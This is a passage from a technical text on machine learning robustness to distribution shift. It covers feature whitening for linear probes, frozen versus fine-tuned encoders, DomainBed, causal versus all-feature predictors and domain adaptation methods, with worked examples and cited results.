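The example with (c, 0.01·s) showed that a norm penalty makes a head rely less on a feature of small scale. The same is true of any direction in the feature space along which the features vary little. Suppose a developer fits a linear head w by minimising the average log loss plus τ‖w‖². Let the centred features x have covariance matrix UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and λⱼ is the variance along direction j.

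1. Whiten the features by setting z = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀx. Every coordinate of z has variance 1, and no two are correlated.
2. Write the head in the same coordinates as v = Λ^(1/2)Uᵀw. Its predictions are unchanged, because wᵀx = vᵀz.
3. Since w = UΛ^(−1/2)v, the penalty becomes τ‖w‖² = τ·Σⱼ vⱼ²/λⱼ.

Each vⱼ measures how much the prediction varies because of direction j, so a regularised head relies more on high-variance directions even when others predict equally well. If a head can separate the training classes perfectly, this remains true as τ approaches zero.

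### What whitening can and cannot do

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. They propose whitening the features before fitting the head, which changes the penalty to τ‖v‖² and requires no group labels.

Their theorem covers a stable feature with mean y, an unstable feature with mean γa, and many pure-noise features. The attribute a is +1 or −1 and has correlation ρ with the label in training. Apart from the factor γ, the stable and unstable features have the same noise variance σ². The number of noise features q and the number of examples n both grow, with q/n approaching a limit above 1. After whitening, the weights of the widest-margin head approach

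(1 + σ² − ρ²)/D on the stable feature and ρσ²/(γD) on the unstable one, where D = (1 + σ²)² − ρ²

Because the second weight contains 1/γ, the unstable feature's contribution to the prediction does not depend on its scale. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, the weights are 0.97 and 0.02/γ, so the head depends almost entirely on the stable feature. With σ = 1, they are 0.40 and 0.24/γ, so the head depends much more on the unstable feature.

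Holstege and colleagues simulated the case σ = 0.1 with 1,000 examples, γ = 5 and an attribute that matched the label in 90% of training examples and 50% of test examples. An ordinary head relied on the large unstable feature and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. Whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when q was below n, and still did much better than no whitening when q was larger. Whitening with the raw sample covariance failed when q was close to n, because it then greatly enlarges directions with almost no variance in the sample. A shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the estimated variances, reduces this problem.

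On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing. It also gave a significant gain on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, where negation words may not be a high-variance feature. Adding whitening to last-layer retraining on balanced data helped on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI.

Whitening cannot help if the unstable feature is the better predictor in training. The weights in the theorem come from a least-squares fit, and the same fit to the two-feature example gives weights of 0.28 on c and 0.67 on s, so the head would still rely more on s.

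Holstege and colleagues also assume that unstable features have high variance. If the first stage has shrunk them instead, whitening should do harm, because it undoes the protection that their small scale provided. This is an inference that they did not test. For φ = (c, 0.01·s) and the small norm penalty used earlier (κ = 0.0001), whitening raises the effective weight on s from 0.12 to about 2.18, and accuracy in deployment falls from 0.8 to 0.1. Whitening therefore seems sensible for an encoder from ordinary training, but risky for one whose invariance depends on keeping unstable features small. A developer who can remove the unstable directions outright, for example with paired inputs, does not have to choose whether to whiten.

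The Waterbirds results give some indirect evidence that rescaling features can hurt performance even when nobody has deliberately shrunk any of them. Whitening beat standardising each feature by 23.6 points, so standardising must have done about 10 points worse than leaving the features alone.

### Decodable features and used features

Developers often check a representation by fitting a small model to recover a quantity from it. Recovering a stable feature shows that a head could use it, but not that the fitted head does. In the two-feature example, a small model can recover c perfectly from (c, s), yet the pooled predictor's yes-or-no answer always follows s.

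Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, show the difference in networks that predict physical systems. In a network trained to predict the next state of a pendulum, a linear fit recovered the energy almost perfectly (R² = 1.00). But when they replaced the value along the fitted direction with the value from another state, the resulting change in the prediction had almost no correlation with the change in energy (−0.01). For a head trained on the same frozen features to output a quantity equivalent to energy, the correlation was 0.97.

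They also trained twelve models on a task with a shortcut. The relevant quantity was perfectly recoverable from all twelve, but the six that relied on the shortcut had an accuracy of 0.14 in the new domain, compared with 1.00 for the other six. A score based on the replacement test had a correlation of 0.97 with this accuracy. Since the models fell into two clusters, the correlation mostly shows that the test can separate the clusters, not that it can predict intermediate accuracies.

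The replacement test can also miss a quantity that the network uses. If the network stores that quantity in several directions, changing one of them may have little effect. Liao and Cao therefore treat their positive results as lower bounds, and a result near zero is weaker evidence than it seems that the network doesn't use the quantity. For a linear head on a frozen representation, a developer can instead edit the input and measure the change in the head's score, as Alavi did.

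### Freezing the representation or fine-tuning it

Instead of freezing the representation, one can fine-tune the whole network on the training domains. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two approaches on ten distribution shifts. Fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than freezing on new data from the training domain (85% against 83%), but lower average accuracy in the new domain (59% against 66%).

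Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features only in directions that occur in the training data. Suppose the label is x₁ + x₂ and a pretrained encoder outputs exactly this sum, but x₂ is always zero in training. Fitting only the head gives a weight of 1, which is correct for any value of x₂. Fine-tuning adjusts both the head weight v, which starts at, say, zero, and the encoder's coefficient b₁ on x₁, which starts at 1. Gradient descent in tiny steps keeps b₁² − v² equal to 1 and stops when v·b₁ = 1, at b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The encoder's coefficient on x₂ stays at 1, so the final prediction is x₁ + 0.79·x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

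Fitting the head first avoids this. In the example, the training error is then already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. On the ten shifts, fitting the head and then fine-tuning everything gave about 69% accuracy in the new domain, higher than with frozen features. It may therefore be best to freeze a pretrained encoder only while fitting the head, although any guarantee for the original φ no longer applies after fine-tuning.

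Freezing also depends on good pretrained features. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, fine-tuning could do better than freezing in the new domain when the encoder was weaker or the domains were very similar. Frozen CLIP's poor results on wildlife camera images, described earlier, fit this pattern. Kirichenko and colleagues found another limit when they tried to make an ImageNet network classify by shape instead of texture. Refitting the last layer on images without their original textures raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81%.

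Later results help explain when ordinary training improves the features. Ye and colleagues started from ImageNet weights, trained on stacked images with a stable half and an unstable half, and then refitted the last layer. Training improved the result when the stable half was less noisy than the unstable half. Otherwise, it left the features worse than the original frozen ones. They therefore propose learning some features without labels, freezing them, and training the rest with labels. On three datasets with shortcuts, this beat other methods by 0.3 to 4.1 points on average.

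Hill and colleagues found that giving rare classes more weight while training a whole network on CelebA led to very poor worst-group accuracy. Refitting only that network's last layer with balanced classes raised the accuracy to about the level of the best class-balanced network. They attribute this improvement to keeping the representation fixed, which avoids the instability of training the whole network on reweighted data.

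## Tests against ordinary training and against predictors that use every feature

A developer with several labelled domains could skip invariance and fit one network to the pooled data, or one tabular model to every available column. Both are simpler than the two-stage pipeline. On most public benchmarks they have done about as well or better in new domains, partly because few of these benchmarks contain the kind of shift that invariance protects against.

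### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, noticed that papers on domain generalisation used different networks, datasets and tuning, which made their results hard to compare. They built a testbed, DomainBed, and ran pooled training and eight other methods under the same conditions:

1. Take one of seven image datasets, hold out one domain and train on the rest.
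2. Train 20 networks per method, each with randomly drawn settings.
3. Choose one of the 20 by a fixed rule and score it on the held-out domain.
4. Do this for every domain, then repeat the whole study three times with new random choices.

The study trained 45,900 networks and compared three rules for step 3. The first uses fresh examples from the training domains, the second leaves out one training domain at a time, and the third uses examples from the test domain. The study does not consider the third a valid way to compare methods, but its results show what better tuning might achieve.

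The table shows accuracy in percent for pooled training and the five methods that match features or heads across domains. MMD matches feature distributions by minimizing the distance between them directly, without an adversary.

| Method | Average, tuned on training domains | Average, tuned by leaving one out | Average, tuned on test domain | Colored-MNIST, tuned on training domains | Colored-MNIST, tuned on test domain |
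|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| Domain-adversarial, per label | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 62.0 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 63.4 |

No method beat pooled training by more than one point on average under any of the rules.

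On Colored-MNIST, some of IRM's 20 settings did much better than pooled training, but tuning on the training domains did not select them, just as ordinary validation selects the wrong predictor in the two-feature example. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 1.8 points lower than pooled training even when tuned on the test domain, so its small lead in the third column comes entirely from Colored-MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored-MNIST is the only dataset where the domain affects how images relate to labels. In the others, the domain probably changes only the images.

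DomainBed does not directly test the two-stage pipeline, because its methods train φ and the head together. Its pooled training also included some invariance, because every method trained on images with random crops, colour changes and conversions to grey, except on the two datasets of digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such augmentation as a way of removing features. They suspect that augmentation, a larger network and careful tuning explain why their pooled training reached 85.7% on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best published result they list. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) add that standard evaluations do not reveal why a method does badly, and propose splitting the method's error into components.

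Larger pretrained models have since raised scores considerably, and they account for most of the gain from CLIP with a domain bottleneck. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* notes that better scores may therefore reflect stronger pretraining rather than better methods. Pretraining also makes it harder to say what counts as a new domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the usual definition requires an unseen test domain but does not address pretrained weights. An encoder trained on web images has probably seen many sketches and cartoons, so holding out the sketches in PACS no longer makes them a new domain for it.

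### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most domain generalization benchmarks cannot show the benefit of removing unstable features. In these benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training domains tend to have higher accuracy in the new one, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". The paper derives conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on unstable features and shows that the pattern should disappear under those conditions, but it persists in most leading benchmarks.

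In the two-feature example, if s matches the label 85% of the time in the new domain, following s still beats following c, and a method that discards s loses five points of accuracy. Following c is better only when s matches less than 80% of the time, so the relationship between s and the label has to weaken enough but doesn't have to reverse. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, similarly says that the correlation must reverse or its signal must become sufficiently weak relative to noise.

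This explains the DomainBed results but doesn't show that the invariance methods work. If a hospital's future sites differ from its present ones only as much as the domains in a typical benchmark do, pooled training is the right choice. Testing protection against harmful shifts requires a benchmark that contains them, and Salaudeen and colleagues list the few that do. They suggest building more such benchmarks from natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

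An average can also hide a harmful shift. Suppose that s matches the label 95% of the time in 85% of the new examples, and 10% of the time in the rest. A predictor that follows s is then right 82% of the time overall, slightly more often than one that follows c, but it is wrong 90% of the time on the remaining 15% of examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for such groups and found coherent subsets in which accuracy on the line no longer holds. Such a search is likely to find some examples on which the better models do worse, so the result depends on the subsets having a recognisable meaning. It still suggests that developers should check accuracy within groups before concluding that a new domain is harmless.

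### Causal features against all features

In 2024, Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, made a comparison that avoids representation learning. They took 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural division into domains. The first stage simply selected columns, using published research and expert advice:

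- "causal" features almost certainly affect the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for;
- "arguably causal" features also include those that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may affect them too;
- "anti-causal" features are almost certainly effects of the label.

The diabetes data had 25 features, and its domains were racial groups. The four causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change what they eat and some treatments increase weight. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

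Nastl and Hardt then trained many kinds of model, from boosted trees to neural networks, on each set of features and tuned them using only the training domains. They trained 42,000 models for the main results. The comparisons in the table allow for statistical error.

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the highest accuracy, both in the training domains and in the new one | 16 of 16 |
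| Arguably causal features did better than causal features in both | 16 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with causal features | 7 of 16 |
| Models on causal features mostly just predicted the commonest label | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain | 5 of 5 |
| IRM and similar methods failed to beat ordinary models on arguably causal features | 8 of 8 |

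The result was robust to mistakes in classifying single features. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task, and none significantly beat the full set except in one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. In that task, accuracy in the new domain rose when they removed the skill that the question tested, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause of the pupil's answer.

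These results are strong evidence against selecting causal features but weaker evidence against selecting stable ones. An invariant representation should include a stable effect of the label, such as a damaged blood vessel in retinopathy, but a causal selection leaves it out. The causal selections also kept very few features, only 5 of 7,491 for hospital mortality, and a predictor with so little information would have low accuracy even without a shift between domains.

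Nastl and Hardt question whether the assumptions of the worst-case theorems describe such data, but stress that they do not dispute the theorems themselves. One explanation they offer for the success of predictors that use all features is that if every domain is a positive reweighting of every other, the classifier with the lowest error in one has the lowest error in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, but not if they may also depend on the label. The domains of the two-feature example are then reweightings of one another, yet the best classifier changes from following s to predicting its opposite.

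### A reply about which features shifted

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature predictors. They used plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each feature's relation to the label differs between domains. Many of the largest differences were for features classified as causal, such as place of birth and race when predicting income, while the relation barely changed for many non-causal features. A predictor using all features therefore had more information that was stable across domains than a causal predictor did. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal classification was wrong or unrecorded variables affected both the features and the outcome.

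They also simulated the opposite case. The label is

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where they call x causal and r non-causal, and s = 1 in training. With s = 1 in the test data, using everything was better. With s = −1, using x alone was better. If x and the components of r are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1, we can find where the two predictors cross over. The squared error is 1 + (1 − s)²·‖b‖² with all features and 1 + s²·‖b‖² with x alone. Discarding r therefore pays only once its effect falls below half its training strength.

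However, r enters this equation in exactly the same way as x, so the simulation's result depends on which coefficient changes, not on which feature is called non-causal. The reply as a whole supports selecting features for their measured stability, but not for their presumed causal status. Expert judgement would be a poor guide for the first stage if it picked the features that shifted most.

Nastl and Hardt think the burden of proof is now on proponents of causal methods to provide real datasets where those methods succeed. They name two candidates: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths across a change of clinical information system.

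### When some causes are missing from the data

Unrecorded causes can make an unstable feature worth keeping. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study the model

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

in which C₁, C₂ and both noises are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The developer observes C₂ and X but not C₁. X doesn't cause Y, but it is a proxy for the missing cause, because X + C₂ equals C₁ plus noise.

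Suppose a developer trains only on unshifted data. The best predictor using C₂ alone is C₂ itself, and the best using both C₂ and X is 1.5·C₂ + 0.5·X. The table gives the squared errors of these two predictors after various shifts.

| Change in the new domain | C₂ alone | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C₁ rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to C₂ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
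| Noise of variance 4 added to X | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to C₁ | 6.0 | 2.5 |

Discarding X helps only when something disturbs X itself. When the missing cause shifts, X becomes more useful, because it is the only feature that reflects the shift.

Invariance tests cannot detect this. If the mean of C₁ varies between training domains, then the average of Y given C₂ varies too, as does the average of Y given C₂ and X. No set of observed features is then invariant, so a method that requires invariance has no features to use. This happened when Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals from four weather variables, with each of 730 days as a domain. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only the features common to every set that passes an invariance test, kept none. Its squared error was 47.4, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all four variables.

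Zuo and Wang's alternative decides separately for each new domain:

1. Fit one predictor on the pooled data for each candidate set of features.
2. Summarise the inputs of each training domain, for example by their variances and correlations.
3. Learn a rule that maps these summaries to the set with the lowest error.
4. In a new domain, compute the summary from unlabelled inputs and apply the rule.

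This lowered the error for bicycle rentals to 33.8. On census income data from 51 states and territories, the gain over ordinary regression was negligible (0.614 against 0.617). The method also needs training domains in which something disturbed the proxy, because otherwise it cannot learn when to drop the proxy.

The last two rows of the table show a limit of every method of this kind. Adding noise to X has exactly the same effect on the distribution of the observed inputs as adding noise to C₁, but X should be removed in the first case and kept in the second. Only labels or outside knowledge can distinguish the two cases.

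### Adapting the head without labels

A developer can go further and change how the head uses each feature. In the two-feature example, suppose we know that c is stable and that c and s are independent given y. If s matches y with probability q in the new domain, then c and s agree with probability

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

In deployment, c and s agree 26% of the time, so q = 0.1. We can then change the weight on s from ln 9 to −ln 9, so that the adapted head treats s as evidence for the opposite label. Its log loss is 0.25, half that of the head on c alone.

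Adapting the head in this way requires a different first stage, because there is nothing to adapt if φ has discarded s. The representation must keep both features and identify which one to trust, since unlabelled data alone cannot show which one that is. Eastwood and colleagues proposed a related approach in 2023. As Zuo and Wang describe it, this approach uses predictions from the stable features as substitute labels for adjusting the unstable ones.

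Zuo and Wang also tested a "contextual" predictor, whose coefficients can all vary with the summary of the domain's inputs. It had the lowest error on the bicycle data, at 30.4. On the census data, it matched their own method when it learned its summary. With a fixed summary, its average error nearly doubled to 1.18, mainly because of Alaska. Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states, so the predictor had to extrapolate, and its error there was 24.1, compared with 0.8 for ordinary regression.

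Their simulations show the same trade-off. The contextual predictor had a lower error than choosing features when the training shifts were as large as the test shifts (1.81 against 2.11). Its error was higher when eight irrelevant features were present (3.02 against 2.15) or when training contained no shifts (3.45 against 2.42). Choosing among fixed predictors is less flexible, but its error can never exceed that of the worst predictor among them.

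### When the rule varies with the domain

Sometimes no single head is right for every domain, however good the features are. In the earlier example of product reviews, detail made camera reviews helpful but reviews of novels unhelpful. *Chaos Is a LADDER* proposes a version of the two-stage pipeline that handles such cases. The first stage trains two encoders, one for content that predicts the label and one for "style" that identifies the domain, and freezes both. The second stage fits a separate head on the content features of each training domain. For a new domain, the method compares the distribution of style in its unlabelled images with that of each training domain and averages the heads of the closest ones, without updating any weights in the encoders or heads.

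The main assumption is that domains with similar styles have similar rules. A developer can check this by testing whether heads transfer better between training domains with more similar styles. The paper reports a positive association on satellite images.

The paper tested the method, called LADDER, on two datasets. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 types of land use, divided by year. iWildCam contains pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, with 64 training locations and 182 classes. All methods started from the same pretrained network. ARM-CML, a rival method, also uses unlabelled images from the new domain. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the last column, which gives macro-F1 on the same scale.

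| Method | FMoW, training domains | FMoW, new domain | iWildCam, new locations | iWildCam, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 55.8 | 46.7 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| IRM | 55.6 | 46.7 | 34.6 | 6.2 |
| ARM-CML | 56.5 | 47.9 | 54.1 | 14.7 |
| Frozen encoders, all heads weighted equally | 58.3 | 49.7 | 44.4 | 4.5 |
| Frozen encoders, closest head only | 57.8 | 49.1 | 58.0 | 11.6 |
| LADDER | 59.1 | 50.2 | 61.7 | 11.6 |

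On FMoW, the frozen encoders with equally weighted heads account for 3.0 of LADDER's 3.5-point gain over pooled training. Weighting the heads by style adds the other half point, so there is little evidence here that the rule varies with style. Every method loses about nine points in the new domain, so the methods that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate in the new one, another example of accuracy on the line.

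On iWildCam, weighting by style adds 17 points. This gain may come less from locations needing different prediction rules than from their having different mixes of species. A head fitted at one location learns how common each species is there, so choosing heads from similar places partly corrects for label shift. LADDER's low macro-F1, which counts rare and common species equally, fits this explanation. It is barely higher than that of pooled training and lower than ARM-CML's. A developer who mainly cares about rare species or rare diseases would not choose LADDER on this evidence.

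### When a few labels are available

With labelled examples from the new domain, a developer no longer needs protection against every possible shift, only a good predictor for this one. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask when knowledge of invariance still helps. In their example, all noises have variance 1 and

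Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₃ = Y + noise, X₄ = Y + noise

In the new domain, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each get an extra shift of t, while the equation for X₄ stays the same. The table gives the squared error of each predictor fitted on plentiful data from the old domain.

| Features used | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only (X₁, X₂) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All stable features (X₁, X₂, X₄) | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
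| All features | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The predictor that uses all features is best until t reaches about 1.22. The predictor that uses only the causes is never best, because it omits X₄, a stable effect of the label. It beats the all-features predictor only once t exceeds about 2.45, so in a comparison like Nastl and Hardt's, the all-features predictor would do better over a wide range of shifts.

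The developer doesn't know t, but can use the labelled examples to choose among the candidates. Kostin and colleagues prove that if the best candidate's error is lower than the others' by a margin Δ, then 1/Δ examples are enough, apart from constants, a logarithmic factor and a minimum that grows with the number of features. They also prove that, for two candidates, no method can reliably avoid an excess error of order Δ with fewer than about 1/Δ examples.

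At t = 3, the margin Δ between the stable features and all features is 0.83, so 1/Δ is about 1. At t = 1.2, the margin is 0.007 and 1/Δ is 150, but choosing wrongly adds only 0.007 to the error. Knowledge of invariance is therefore easiest to use when the shift is large, which is also when a wrong choice adds the most error.

The number of labelled examples needed also depends on how the candidate is chosen. Picking the one with the lowest error on those examples may require a number of order 1/Δ², because random variation in the errors can hide a small margin. Kostin and colleagues instead start by discarding candidates whose predictions are far from those of a regression fitted only to the new domain. They then average the remaining candidates, discard those far from the average, and repeat. If no candidate remains after the first step, the method returns that regression, so it should not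 do much worse than ignoring the old data.

With enough labels, that regression makes the invariant predictor unnecessary. In the example, the best possible error in the new domain is 1/3, and the predictor on stable features exceeds it by 1/6 however much old data is used to fit it. A regression on all four features has five coefficients, including the intercept, and its excess error with n labelled examples is roughly (1/3)·5/n. This falls below 1/6 at about n = 10, or at a somewhat larger n in practice, because the approximation underestimates the excess for small samples. With thousands of features, the regression would need many more labels to do better than the invariant predictor, so a clinic with a few dozen graded photographs could still do better with a head fitted on stable features using data from elsewhere.
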